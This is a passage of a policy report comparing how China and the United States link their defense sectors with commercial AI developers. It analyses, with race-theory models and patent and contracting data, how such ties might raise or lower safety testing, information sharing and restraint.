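# Military-Civil Integration of AI in China and the United States, and Its Effects on Safety

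## What is being compared

Military-civil integration is the sharing of research, technology, facilities and money between a country's defense sector and its commercial economy. It matters in artificial intelligence because private companies build the most capable systems and armed forces want to use them. China pursues integration under a national policy called military-civil fusion. The United States has no single equivalent policy and relies on contracts, specialist buying offices and changes to defense purchasing rules. In both countries, companies that sell mainly to civilians end up doing military work, which could improve or worsen safety. Military customers might test a model harder than its maker did and share what they found. They might also want it quickly, keep its failures secret and press the maker to remove the model's limits.

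Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes these as the most advanced foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and customers then put to many uses. This generality attracts military buyers because a model that drafts a company's reports and finds bugs in its software can also sift intelligence, help plan operations and look for weak points in an enemy's networks. US defense and security agencies have reportedly used Claude models from the American developer Anthropic for all three.

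Armed forces go to companies for such tools because companies now pay for most research. US defense research and development made up 36 percent of the world's research and development spending in 1960 and 3.1 percent in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021). Defense research budgets grew in real terms over those decades, but other countries and American business raised theirs much faster, and the share of US research funded by business rose from a third to 71 percent. Some of the fall in the defense share reflects a narrower definition of research that the US government adopted for its 2017 budget. By 2024, commercial firms led progress in 11 of the 14 fields that the US Department of Defense lists as critical technology, according to Beck's *DIU 3.0* (2024).

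Chinese strategists reason in much the same way. Lafferty's *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms* quotes an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, according to which new technology mostly passed from military to civilian use in the twentieth century but now usually starts in the civilian sector. Beijing also has a financial motive. Its leaders have been reluctant to raise defense spending steeply, partly because many in China believe that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to match American military budgets. Sharing laboratories and suppliers between the military and the civilian economy looked like a way to strengthen the military without a steep increase in spending.

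### The Chinese policy

The policy at first ran mostly the other way, from the military to civilians. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration, which encouraged military-linked state-owned enterprises to make civilian and dual-use goods (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*). The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* describes the early priority as rebuilding a civilian economy that Mao's policies had devastated.

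The 1991 Gulf War changed the purpose of integration in China. It convinced Chinese strategists that technology decides wars, and during the 1990s integration began to take hold as a way to modernize the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Progress was slow. According to *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, private companies struggled to raise capital for defense work, and senior officers kept buying from the state conglomerates they knew, in some cases because of graft.

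Few people in the United States noticed when Hu Jintao called for "Military-Civil Fusion with Chinese characteristics" in 2007, according to *Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024). The Chinese wording had changed from "combining" the two sectors (*junmin jiehe*) to "fusing" them (*junmin ronghe*). Lafferty translates the newer term as "civil-military integration" too, so the same policy has two English names in the literature.

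Xi Jinping raised military-civil fusion to a national strategy in March 2015, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later. The Five-Year Plan of 2016 devoted a subsection to it, singling out the sea, space and cyberspace. In 2017 the party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its first director, and every province then set up its own commission. China's national AI plan of July 2017 applied the strategy to AI so that the armed forces could use advances made by companies and civilian researchers. Deng had wanted defense firms to help the economy, while Xi wanted to join the two in what official language calls an "integrated national strategic system". CNAS sees this attention as a sign of weakness, arguing that Xi would not have needed a commission if the earlier reforms had worked.

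*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, finds no public use of the phrase "military-civil fusion" by Xi after 2019, and none in later government work reports or the Five-Year Plan outlines of 2021 and March 2026. According to the article, Beijing continued the policy but stopped talking about it because of American pressure. Senior US officials began denouncing fusion by name in 2019. In May 2020 President Trump barred entry to Chinese students and researchers with links to it, and in November he cited it when restricting investment in companies that support the PLA.

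The evidence for the second half of that claim is good but piecemeal. The party's charter still listed fusion among its strategies after the 2022 revision, and Shandong's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. Guangdong's 2021 plan has almost nothing about fusion in the main text, but an appendix mentions a forthcoming five-year plan for its "deep development". A laboratory in Qingdao that had "Maritime Military-Civil Fusion" in its name is now called a laboratory for applied marine science. None of this establishes how much the surviving offices do. McFaul and colleagues are more cautious about motive, calling the reasons for the silence unclear, but they agree that Beijing's goals for the defense sector have stayed the same.

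### The American route

The United States started from a position that China was trying to reach. During the Second World War the federal government took charge of research on a scale it had never attempted, and it kept funding it afterwards. Between 1955 and 1966, defense and space flight accounted for 81 percent of the growth in federal research funding. Companies and universities did much of the work under contract. Silicon Valley grew out of this partnership, which CNAS credits with the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth aircraft.

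By the 2010s the link between the Pentagon and the technology industry had, in Beck's words, "eroded to nearly nothing". Defense Secretary Ash Carter founded the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015, the same year that Xi elevated fusion, to find commercial technology and get it to the forces quickly. The unit used Other Transaction Authority, which lets the Pentagon sign agreements outside most ordinary procurement rules. Beck, who was running the unit when he published his account, reports more than 80 prototypes by early 2024, of which 52 led to products in military hands, but concedes that the forces rarely adopted these products widely enough to change a war plan.

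In June 2018 the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and told it to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In a December 2021 memo, the Pentagon ordered the creation of a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which opened in February 2022. Its head, Martell (2024), told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that the office combined four organizations, including the Pentagon's chief data officer and its main data-analysis platform.

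Contracts for frontier models came next. Anthropic had said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put such models on classified government networks. On July 14, 2025, the new office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little prompting. It called this approach "commercial-first". The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each award, but that ceiling doesn't show how much it actually spent. The Defense Department, which the administration has also called the Department of War since late 2025, released an AI strategy in January 2026.

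The two histories are connected. Chinese experts have studied American practice for decades and call it by their own term, military-civil fusion. Many of them regard the United States as the most fused country in the world. The Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA, directed a contest in machine reading for military intelligence, in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission set up a "rapid-response small group", first in Shenzhen, a center of the technology industry, with much the same job as the Defense Innovation Unit. Carter had Chinese military investment in mind when he founded that unit.

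### Sharing assets and compelling companies

American debate about fusion often conflates integration with state leverage. Integration is the extent to which the defense and commercial sectors share assets. State leverage is a government's power to make a company comply, whether by law, contract, blacklisting or informal pressure.

The laboratory in Qingdao is an example of integration. A civilian marine science institute and the PLA Navy's Submarine Academy founded it together in 2016, pooling staff and equipment. As far as the published account shows, neither was forced to take part. The laboratory's members have fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors, which makes these research instruments usable for hunting submarines.

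An American episode illustrates leverage as well as any Chinese one. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. The department lifted the controls on June 30. No research or money passed between the company and the military as a result.

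Leverage can be high where integration is low, and China around 2020 is the best example. CNAS looked for a law requiring Chinese companies to share their technology with the military and did not find one. Vice President Mike Pence claimed in 2019 that they must do so "by law and presidential fiat", and *The Staged Death* still describes fusion as a requirement on companies and individuals. The passage that critics had cited is in the Communist Party's charter, which lists fusion among its strategies for party members. The National Defense Law of 1997 and the National Security Law of 2015 impose duties on everybody, but in terms too vague to amount to a program of compulsory technology transfer. Legislators put a dedicated fusion law on the agenda in 2012 but had not passed it by 2020.

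CNAS accepts that the party-state can get a technology it badly wants without a statute, and that an American company in the same position could more easily go to court or to the press. Yet Chinese experts estimate that only about 2 percent of China's private high-tech firms did defense work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles. Companies can also be slow to comply. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi eventually handed it over printed on paper. Coercion can get the state a file or an invention, but it is a poor way to get thousands of suppliers to cooperate on a complicated weapon, and CNAS finds that Beijing relies more on incentives.

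Integration and the government's power over companies affect safety differently. Shared engineers and facilities may let a military user discover that a model fails in the field. Whether the developer then repairs it depends on its contract, its conscience and how much pressure the government can apply, and the same pressure can also make a developer remove a safeguard. A government could therefore leave companies' safety rules alone in a highly integrated country, or override them at will in one with little integration. Integration can also vary within a country, which may share a great deal through one of the four channels (research, technology, facilities and money) and little through another.

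### Testing, information and restraint

"Safety" is too broad to compare as a single quantity, so three narrower questions apply to every case, whether Chinese, American or between the two governments.

This report compares what happened to safety testing in the two countries. Safety testing means checking, before or during use, whether a system fails, can be misused or acts against its operators' intentions. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Military systems also need operational testing, in which people independent of the builders and buyers try the system under realistic conditions. A chatbot that does well on a laboratory benchmark may still do badly when the officer using it is tired, its data feed is broken or an enemy is trying to deceive it.

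Information sharing needs to be compared separately for each recipient. Test results, incident reports and safety methods can go to the government, other developers, the public or a rival state. Under a classified contract, the Pentagon may learn more about a model than it knew before while the public learns less, so describing the change simply as more or less sharing would be misleading.

The last question is about restraint, which means declining or delaying a use, a release or a weapon on safety or ethical grounds. Companies and states can both show restraint, for example when a developer refuses to let its model choose targets or a government decides not to field a weapon. Delays caused by a lack of money or chips do not count.

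These three can conflict, which is the main reason to ask about them separately. A developer that does no military work shows restraint, but it never learns how its model behaves in military use. The army may turn to another model, perhaps one that anyone can download and whose maker has no way to learn about failures. A company deep inside a defense program may test more thoroughly than it ever did for civilian customers but lose the freedom to say no.

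### Why there is no clean test of cause

This report compares only two countries, and they differ in their courts, press, party systems and the strength of their AI companies. Any of these differences could account for a difference in safety testing or disclosure. An ideal study would compare safety across many countries that differed only in how closely their militaries and AI companies work together.

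Secrecy makes military-civil integration hard even to describe. McFaul and colleagues assembled what they believe to be the largest public dataset of Chinese military AI contracts, but they had no access to classified contracts and warn that their dataset does not represent everything the PLA buys. They do not claim that fusion policy caused the spread of new suppliers they found, though that would be a much simpler claim than one about safety. Because Beijing has been silent about the policy since 2019, a missing document may mean that an activity has stopped or only that officials no longer publish information about it. Some American evidence is also classified, but lawsuits and congressional oversight make more of it public.

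The remaining difficulty is that several things changed at about the same time. The Pentagon's first big contracts for frontier models came in July 2025, a few months into a new administration with its own views on regulation, while the models were improving quickly and officials in both capitals were citing the other country as a reason to hurry. If an American office tested less in 2026 than in 2024, the cause could be closer work with AI companies, budget politics, or fear of falling behind China, which would have pushed toward speed even if the Pentagon had bought nothing from Silicon Valley. In individual cases, it is often possible to establish who decided whether to test, disclose, or go along with a demand, what reason they gave, and whether the military's demand came before or after the change, though this is more modest than a causal estimate.

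## How military ties can change a developer's safety choices

A developer deciding how long to test a model weighs what it could lose from a failure against the business it might lose by releasing late. A military customer can change both. It can also change what the developer knows about the dangers and who makes the final decision on a release. Some of these changes favor safety.

### Pressures in both directions

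The most obvious way military contracts can discourage testing is by rewarding speed. If a defense ministry signs with whichever company delivers first, each week of testing raises a company's risk of losing the contract. The pressure to cut testing grows when officials believe a rival state is close behind.

Secrecy gives a developer less to lose when its model fails. When a civilian chatbot misbehaves, users post the evidence and competitors see it. When a model misreads an image inside a classified system, the people who saw the error usually aren't allowed to discuss it, and the engineers who could fix the model may lack the clearance to see the record. The developer's reputation doesn't suffer, and other developers learn nothing from the failure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and would make it much harder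 for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

A government can also indemnify a contractor, which means promising to cover its losses if something goes wrong. This can be reasonable, since a company may refuse to build something whose failure could bankrupt it. But the company then has less of its own money at stake if its tests miss a problem. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), racing stops only if developers themselves bear enough of the losses from a catastrophe.

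People don't always respond to private risk in the way this argument requires. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but raising it from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference. In an unplanned analysis, players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result is statistically significant only when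 the analysis accounts for each player's first move. Players in a short game are very different from a company with lawyers and insurers, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that making developers pay for failures would be enough to make them careful.

Governments can also make refusal expensive. A company that declines to lift a safeguard may lose both the contract in question and its other government sales. The main American example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. Such a punishment also affects other developers, because they see what a refusal costs.

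Military customers can also push developers toward more safety. A defense ministry can refuse to pay without test evidence, which ordinary consumers can rarely do. Its agencies also have information that companies lack. Testers have to know which steps in building a biological weapon are hard before they can tell whether a model would help someone build one, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that such evaluations involve sensitive national-security information. A company with no government ties might test for the wrong thing.

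Weapons engineers also work to safety standards that have no civilian counterpart. American nuclear weapons carry locks that prevent unauthorized detonation, and in the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of these locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from preventing accidents, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. It is unclear how far this tradition carries over to AI, because nobody has written down everything a general-purpose model must not do, while engineers can specify exactly when a bomb must not go off.

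Finally, one authority over several developers could order all of them to stop. A company that stopped alone would give the others an advantage. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed, and that consolidation or a cautious public developer can help in some settings. But an authority that can stop a release can also hurry one. Officials who could make Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026 could use the same leverage to demand a model sooner.

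### One firm and one contract

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A company is deciding whether to test a system thoroughly before handing it to a defense ministry. Thorough testing lowers the probability of a serious failure by 0.05, and a failure would cost the company 500 (in millions of dollars, say). Testing also takes time, which brings a 0.1 chance of losing a contract worth 200 to a faster rival. The company tests if

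*fall in failure probability × its own loss from failure > chance of losing the contract through delay × value of the contract.*

The left side is 0.05 × 500 = 25 and the right side is 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the company tests. If the government agrees to cover 200 of the loss, the company's share falls to 300 and the left side to 15, so the company skips the tests. The system is the same, and a failure would do the same harm to soldiers or civilians, but the company's calculation never included that harm.

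The company skips the tests if its own loss drops below 400, or if the loss stays at 500 but the contract is worth more than 250. Punishment raises the same side of the inequality as a larger contract does. If losing this contract would also cost the company 100 in other government sales, the right side rises to 0.1 × 300 = 30, and a company that would have tested no longer does.

Suppose instead that the ministry keeps the indemnity but pays only for tested systems. A company that skips the tests earns nothing. One that tests has a 0.9 chance of earning 200, so its expected profit is 180 minus the expected cost of any remaining failures. At a loss of 300 per failure, testing is better unless the tested system would still fail more than 60 percent of the time. The chance of losing the contract through delay should also shrink, because the rival has to test too.

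A testing requirement only works if somebody other than the company judges what counts as tested. Otherwise the company will look for the cheapest test that qualifies, so the Pentagon's cuts to its independent testing office matter even where testing is still formally required. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) also recommends public procurement, together with taxes on AI, to reduce the danger of a race, partly because such measures would lower the contestants' payoff. An ordinary defense contract raises that payoff, so whether government buying eases or intensifies a race depends on the terms of the purchase.

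### A race between developers

The example treats the chance of a faster rival as fixed. In practice, the rival is making the same calculation, and each company has more reason to hurry when the other does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

Several teams (*n*) compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between zero and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Precautions can lower a score by at most 1, so capability usually decides the race when *μ* is large, and recklessness usually decides it when *μ* is small.

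A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, so a team does not care who succeeds when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Take first the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team shaves a tiny amount *ε* off its safety, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the gain from cutting is *εse*/*μ*. The cost arises in the races it would have won anyway, where a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, which comes to *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, and solving for *s* gives

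*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With four teams, the chance is 75 percent. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

A military tie is most likely to affect enmity, *e*. A company that loses to a domestic competitor loses sales, but if its government convinces it that losing means a hostile army gets the technology, *e* moves toward 1. A government could also lower the risk by merging projects or building trust between the companies it buys from. Armstrong and colleagues recommend both, though not with armies in mind.

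When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut the most corners, because a strong team expects to win without doing so. The strongest team still wins, so a dangerous outcome requires every team to be weak. If instead every team knows every capability, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity level *e*. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. Any more caution would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut its own precautions and overtake. Knowing a rival's progress can therefore be dangerous, because teams that learn they are evenly matched have reason to take fewer precautions.

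The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is never the riskier case. But the claim in the paper's abstract that danger grows the more teams know about each other is too strong. In the second row, openness is safer than private knowledge because, at low enmity, even a modest lead allows the leader to be more cautious. The paper's discussion of the results includes this exception.

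### When rivals can see each other

In that model the better score wins every time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They have two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 1 a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time, and at *m* = 10 it wins 88 percent. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the earlier model returns.

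Luck makes states more careful, since cutting corners gains them less. It also affects whether openness makes a race safer. With the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (*μ* = 1.44, enmity 0.9), knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and riskier above that. The added risk is not large everywhere above 6, though. With the same values and no luck at all, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49 percent whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities. The case for keeping capabilities secret therefore holds only for close and fairly predictable races between bitter rivals, and its strength varies even there.

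Two extensions bear on military AI. If the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, which is plausible when both armies field their systems, each side invests less in safety because it gets only part of the benefit. Expected safety rises when a disaster harms the participants more, which fits the worry about indemnity. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this second result to regimes. They suppose that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and that a democracy will cut its own precautions when it races an autocracy. The premise rests on research about wartime casualties, not on evidence about how carefully Chinese or American developers test.

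The historical cases give the model mixed support. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. A launch failed that December, and a satellite reached orbit in January. That looks like an open race between close rivals. In the missile race of the same years, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The danger in that race was an arms buildup, and the case doesn't show that anyone skipped a safety test.

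All of this assumes that each side chooses its safety level once. If rivals make choices continually, information also lets each respond to the other's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that would both gain if neither outpaced safety research, but that see each other's progress only after a lag. A firm that speeds up can do so undetected for the length of the lag. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and the lag is six months, that firm gains a lead of three months' work at top speed before its rival responds. Restraint fails at any lag when the danger is low, survives only if the lag is short enough when the danger is moderate, and can survive any lag when the danger is very high.

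Classified military work makes developers slower to notice that a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms that are too slow to detect a rival's halt may rationally race until disaster strikes. But if the firms only half trust each other, faster detection can tempt each of them to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

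Restraint by one company achieves less than a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under a common rule. If one of them adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way. Gan attributes 44 to 65 percent of the added risk to the contest for the prize, depending on how dangerous full speed is. That share partly reflects the method, because Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research and then adjusts the strength of the prize incentive until the model reproduces that figure. Any part of the figure that the other motives don't explain is therefore attributed to the prize.

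### What the models leave out

The race models here all have teams, firms or states competing directly. Their largest omission is the customer, since none includes a ministry buying from a developer whose interests differ from its own. Any conclusion about military ties is therefore an inference about how those ties would change enmity, the size of the prize, the number of competitors or the visibility of their work.

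The models also treat secrecy crudely. In them, competitors know each other's capabilities, don't know them, or learn them after a fixed delay. Real governments bluff, spy and choose what to reveal, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The models also leave out secrecy about failures, since no team ever learns from another team's accident.

A developer whose civilian sales far exceed its Pentagon awards could lose more from a public failure than its military contract is worth, so it might test thoroughly even if the military doesn't require it. A small firm that sells only to the military lacks this incentive. Extra money can also affect safety in either direction. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring powerful AI sooner, but that their effect on risk reverses once the number of competitors passes a critical point.

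Some firms will refuse profitable work on principle, which would be a mistake under the inequality above. But principles do not always lead to restraint. A company that believes it is the only careful developer will think a rival's victory very dangerous, which is high enmity in the race model.

Safety testing can improve a weapon's performance by finding failures that the developer can then fix. Commanders want systems that work, which is probably the strongest reason to doubt that military demand must erode testing. This reason is weaker for dangers that do not make a system less useful to the military, such as the risk that a model would also help outsiders build weapons.

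### What one would expect to see

Each mechanism leaves traces that someone could look for.

| Mechanism | Expected if it is at work | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for speed | Test periods shrink after a deadline or award, and officials cite a rival's progress | Projects slip because of failed tests and suppliers keep their contracts |
| Secrecy about failures | Failures come to light through leaks, lawsuits or audits, and the same fault recurs at other developers | Military users report faults to the developer, which warns others |
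| Protection from liability | A developer tests indemnified uses less than similar uses without indemnity | It runs the same tests on both |
| Punished refusal | Developers drop use restrictions after a threat, or after another company loses business | Developers keep their limits and their contracts |
| Buyer demands test evidence | Developers run new tests before bidding, and the buyer turns some systems down | The buyer accepts systems with missing or failed tests |
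| Classified threat knowledge | Developers change tests or safeguards after official briefings | Agencies collect results and give nothing back |
| Military engineering standards | Military versions pass tests that civilian versions never faced | The ministry waives its standards for commercial software |
| One authority able to halt | It stops several developers at once on safety grounds | It uses its power to speed up releases |

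A developer that publishes fewer test results after signing a defense contract may be testing less, or it may be testing as much as before in a classified facility. Commercial rivalry can also shorten test periods without any military involvement. The most informative comparisons are therefore between developers with and without defense business over the same months, or between one developer's military and civilian products.

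## How integrated the two countries are

American officials tend to think China's military and commercial sectors are more closely integrated than America's, while Chinese scholars tend to think the reverse. By January 2020, as CNAS describes, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had raised the American concern about China at a meeting of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association. Others were urging Microsoft and Google to stop working with Chinese partners. Chinese writers on military-civil fusion, meanwhile, were treating the American system as the one to catch up with.

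Both views may be sincere. People who work in a defense bureaucracy know its failures in detail but see few of the other country's. American officials have watched startups run out of money while waiting for contracts, and Chinese officers have watched the same state conglomerates repeatedly win them. China's policy is also easier to see, because it has a name, a national commission and a commission in every province, while most American integration happens through ordinary contracts that nobody calls a strategy. And people who want reform in either country are more persuasive at home if the rival seems to be ahead.

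American specialists were more doubtful than American officials, though their views were well-informed judgments rather than measurements. CNAS thought it far from certain that fusion would succeed, and noted that China's own leaders worried about the slow pace of reform. Elsa Kania, who co-wrote the CNAS brief, later testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. In that testimony, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Kania (2023) said that fusion was unlikely to produce the seamless system the party wanted. She still considered it an important part of China's effort to catch up, above all in fields such as AI and quantum computing, where the American lead is not secure.

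### Scoring both countries

In 2025 Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared how integrated the defense and commercial sectors are in China and the United States. He scored each country from 1 to 4, with 4 the most integrated, on how the two sectors share research, technology, facilities and money, and gave the four scores equal weight. Overall, the United States scored nearly three times as high as China.

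The table gives the main figures. The last two rows use patent data collected by another researcher, Raymond Wang, and the final column is calculated by division.

| Measure | China | United States | US figure ÷ Chinese figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private suppliers | about 22,000 | about 60,000 | 2.7 |
| Competitive contracting | 25% of projects | about 90% of contract actions, or 50–60% by value | 3.6, or 2.0–2.4 by value |
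| Staff at comparable research centers | about 70 | about 3,000 | 43 |
| Yearly military investment (Chinese fusion funds, one US small-business program) | about $250 million | $4 billion | 16 |
| Civilian patents cited per defense patent | about 2.9 | about 9.3 | 3.2 |
| The reverse flow, from defense to civilian patents | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The American figure is higher in every row, but the rows differ a lot in how much they prove.

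The supplier numbers are weak evidence of integration. The United States has more suppliers, but one would expect that, since it spent about three times as much as China on its armed forces in 2024, as estimated by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Per billion dollars of military spending, China has about 70 licensed private suppliers and the United States about 60. A license also only permits a company to sell, so a licensed company may have sold nothing, or only ordinary goods such as office furniture.

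Competition for contracts matters because an outsider can't join a defense program if the buyer has already chosen an insider. The American share of contracts awarded competitively can be measured by contract actions or by dollars, while the Chinese figure counts projects. One contract action can be anything from a box of spare parts to a submarine. The American share is much lower in dollars because American buyers put most small purchases out to bid, but often only one company can do the largest jobs. Still, the American share is at least double the Chinese one by either measure, and percentages need no adjustment for the size of the budget.

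Competition is an imperfect sign of integration, though. Two state conglomerates bidding against each other would raise the Chinese percentage without involving any commercial company. The Pentagon can also award a commercial company a contract that nobody else bid for, which lowers the American percentage while making the two sectors more integrated.

There is little sign that China has fixed its purchasing system since. War on the Rocks, an American defense publication, reports that plans for the next phase of Chinese military reform include tighter budgets, stricter buying rules and stronger supervision to root out corruption in major projects. A purge of senior figures had made the corruption hard to ignore. The same plans list deeper military-civil fusion as a second task. China's army will find it hard to attract companies that have other customers while it still needs basic controls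 on its spending.

For the money row, Ding estimates what Chinese funds actually invest in military work in a year, because a fund's announced size is usually a target for several years of fundraising and a fusion fund can also back civilian businesses. Even on generous assumptions, the estimate is about $250 million. The American figure is 16 times as large, or about 5 times as large after adjusting for the difference in military budgets. If only half of the American money were relevant to defense, the adjusted figure would still be more than twice as large. But special funds are a small part of how either state pays for military technology. China can also subsidize its conglomerates directly or have state banks lend to them, and this row would not include that money.

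The staff comparison gives the largest ratio, but it deserves the least weight because it covers only a handful of research centers. These can illustrate a difference in scale, but they are not a representative sample. A country could spread the same number of researchers over many small centers or keep them in universities.

### Following the patents

The patent data in *Guns and butter*, Wang's paper in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, are the most systematic part of the evidence, because the method treats both countries alike and others can repeat it. A patent application cites the earlier inventions it builds on. If a military patent cites a civilian one, some knowledge has probably passed from the civilian economy to the defense sector. The paper counts such cases in four steps.

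1. Collect every active defense patent published between 2012 and 2022. The commercial database PatSnap had 116,097 of them.
2. Find the civilian patents that these cite, which Wang calls backward spillover.
3. Find the civilian patents that later cite them, or forward spillover.
4. Keep only the citations in which both patents belong to organizations in the same country.

Suppose a Chinese arms maker patents a drone and cites three Chinese battery patents and one Japanese one. The backward count is three, because the fourth step removes the Japanese patent. If a Chinese maker of crop-spraying equipment later cites the drone patent, the forward count is one.

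According to Ding, an average American defense patent draws on about 9.3 civilian patents, and a Chinese one on about 2.9. The gap is much smaller in the other direction, at 2.6 against 1.8. The flow from civilian to defense technology matters more for AI, since armed forces are trying to absorb something that civilians invented. Wang finds that China can produce knowledge flows on a large scale but does so inefficiently, and expects the American defense sector to keep its advantage in drawing on civilian technology if present trends continue. Wang thinks politicians should moderate their claim that China has an "authoritarian advantage", meaning that a government able to mobilize its bureaucracy and set ambitious targets will beat democracies at technology.

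Wang calls the measure noisy. One likely problem is that the two countries cite differently. American applicants must by law disclose earlier inventions that they know are relevant to their own, while patent examiners add most of the citations in Chinese patents. American patents of every kind therefore tend to cite more. If this difference alone doubled the number of citations in American patents, correcting for it would reduce the 3.2-to-1 gap in backward spillover to 1.6 to 1 and turn the small American lead in forward spillover into a Chinese one. Forward spillover is also biased in China's favor, because China files a very large number of patents and so has more that could cite any given defense invention. Corrections of this size would probably not reverse the backward result, but they could change its magnitude considerably.

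The count also misses military inventions that either country keeps secret, because secret patents don't appear in public databases. The fourth step leaves out foreign knowledge, so a Chinese defense company that builds mainly on American or Japanese civilian patents would look isolated in Wang's data, even though it might be learning a great deal.

### The Soviet warning

Ding also checks the approach against the Soviet Union, an earlier rival whose integration outsiders misjudged. In 1971 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced that 42 percent of the defense industry's output went to civilian uses. Western analysts took this as a sign that the defense sector was closely tied to the rest of the economy.

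The number measured civilian products, not the exchange between military and civilian work that integration requires. A Soviet defense ministry could run a missile plant and a refrigerator plant without any knowledge passing between them, and the refrigerators would still count as civilian output. Secrecy rules kept military methods out of civilian factories, and the armed forces had first claim on the best materials and engineers, so the civilian side often got what was left.

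China could have reported equally flattering statistics in the 1980s, when state arms makers were producing motorcycles and other consumer goods under Deng's reforms. A better measure would track whether knowledge, staff or money moves between the military and civilian sectors. Patent citations come close to that, and competitive contracting at least shows whether outside firms have a chance of winning military work. The number of licensed suppliers has the same flaw as Brezhnev's figure, because a company can hold a license for years while its only dealings with the military are sales.

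### How far to trust the scores

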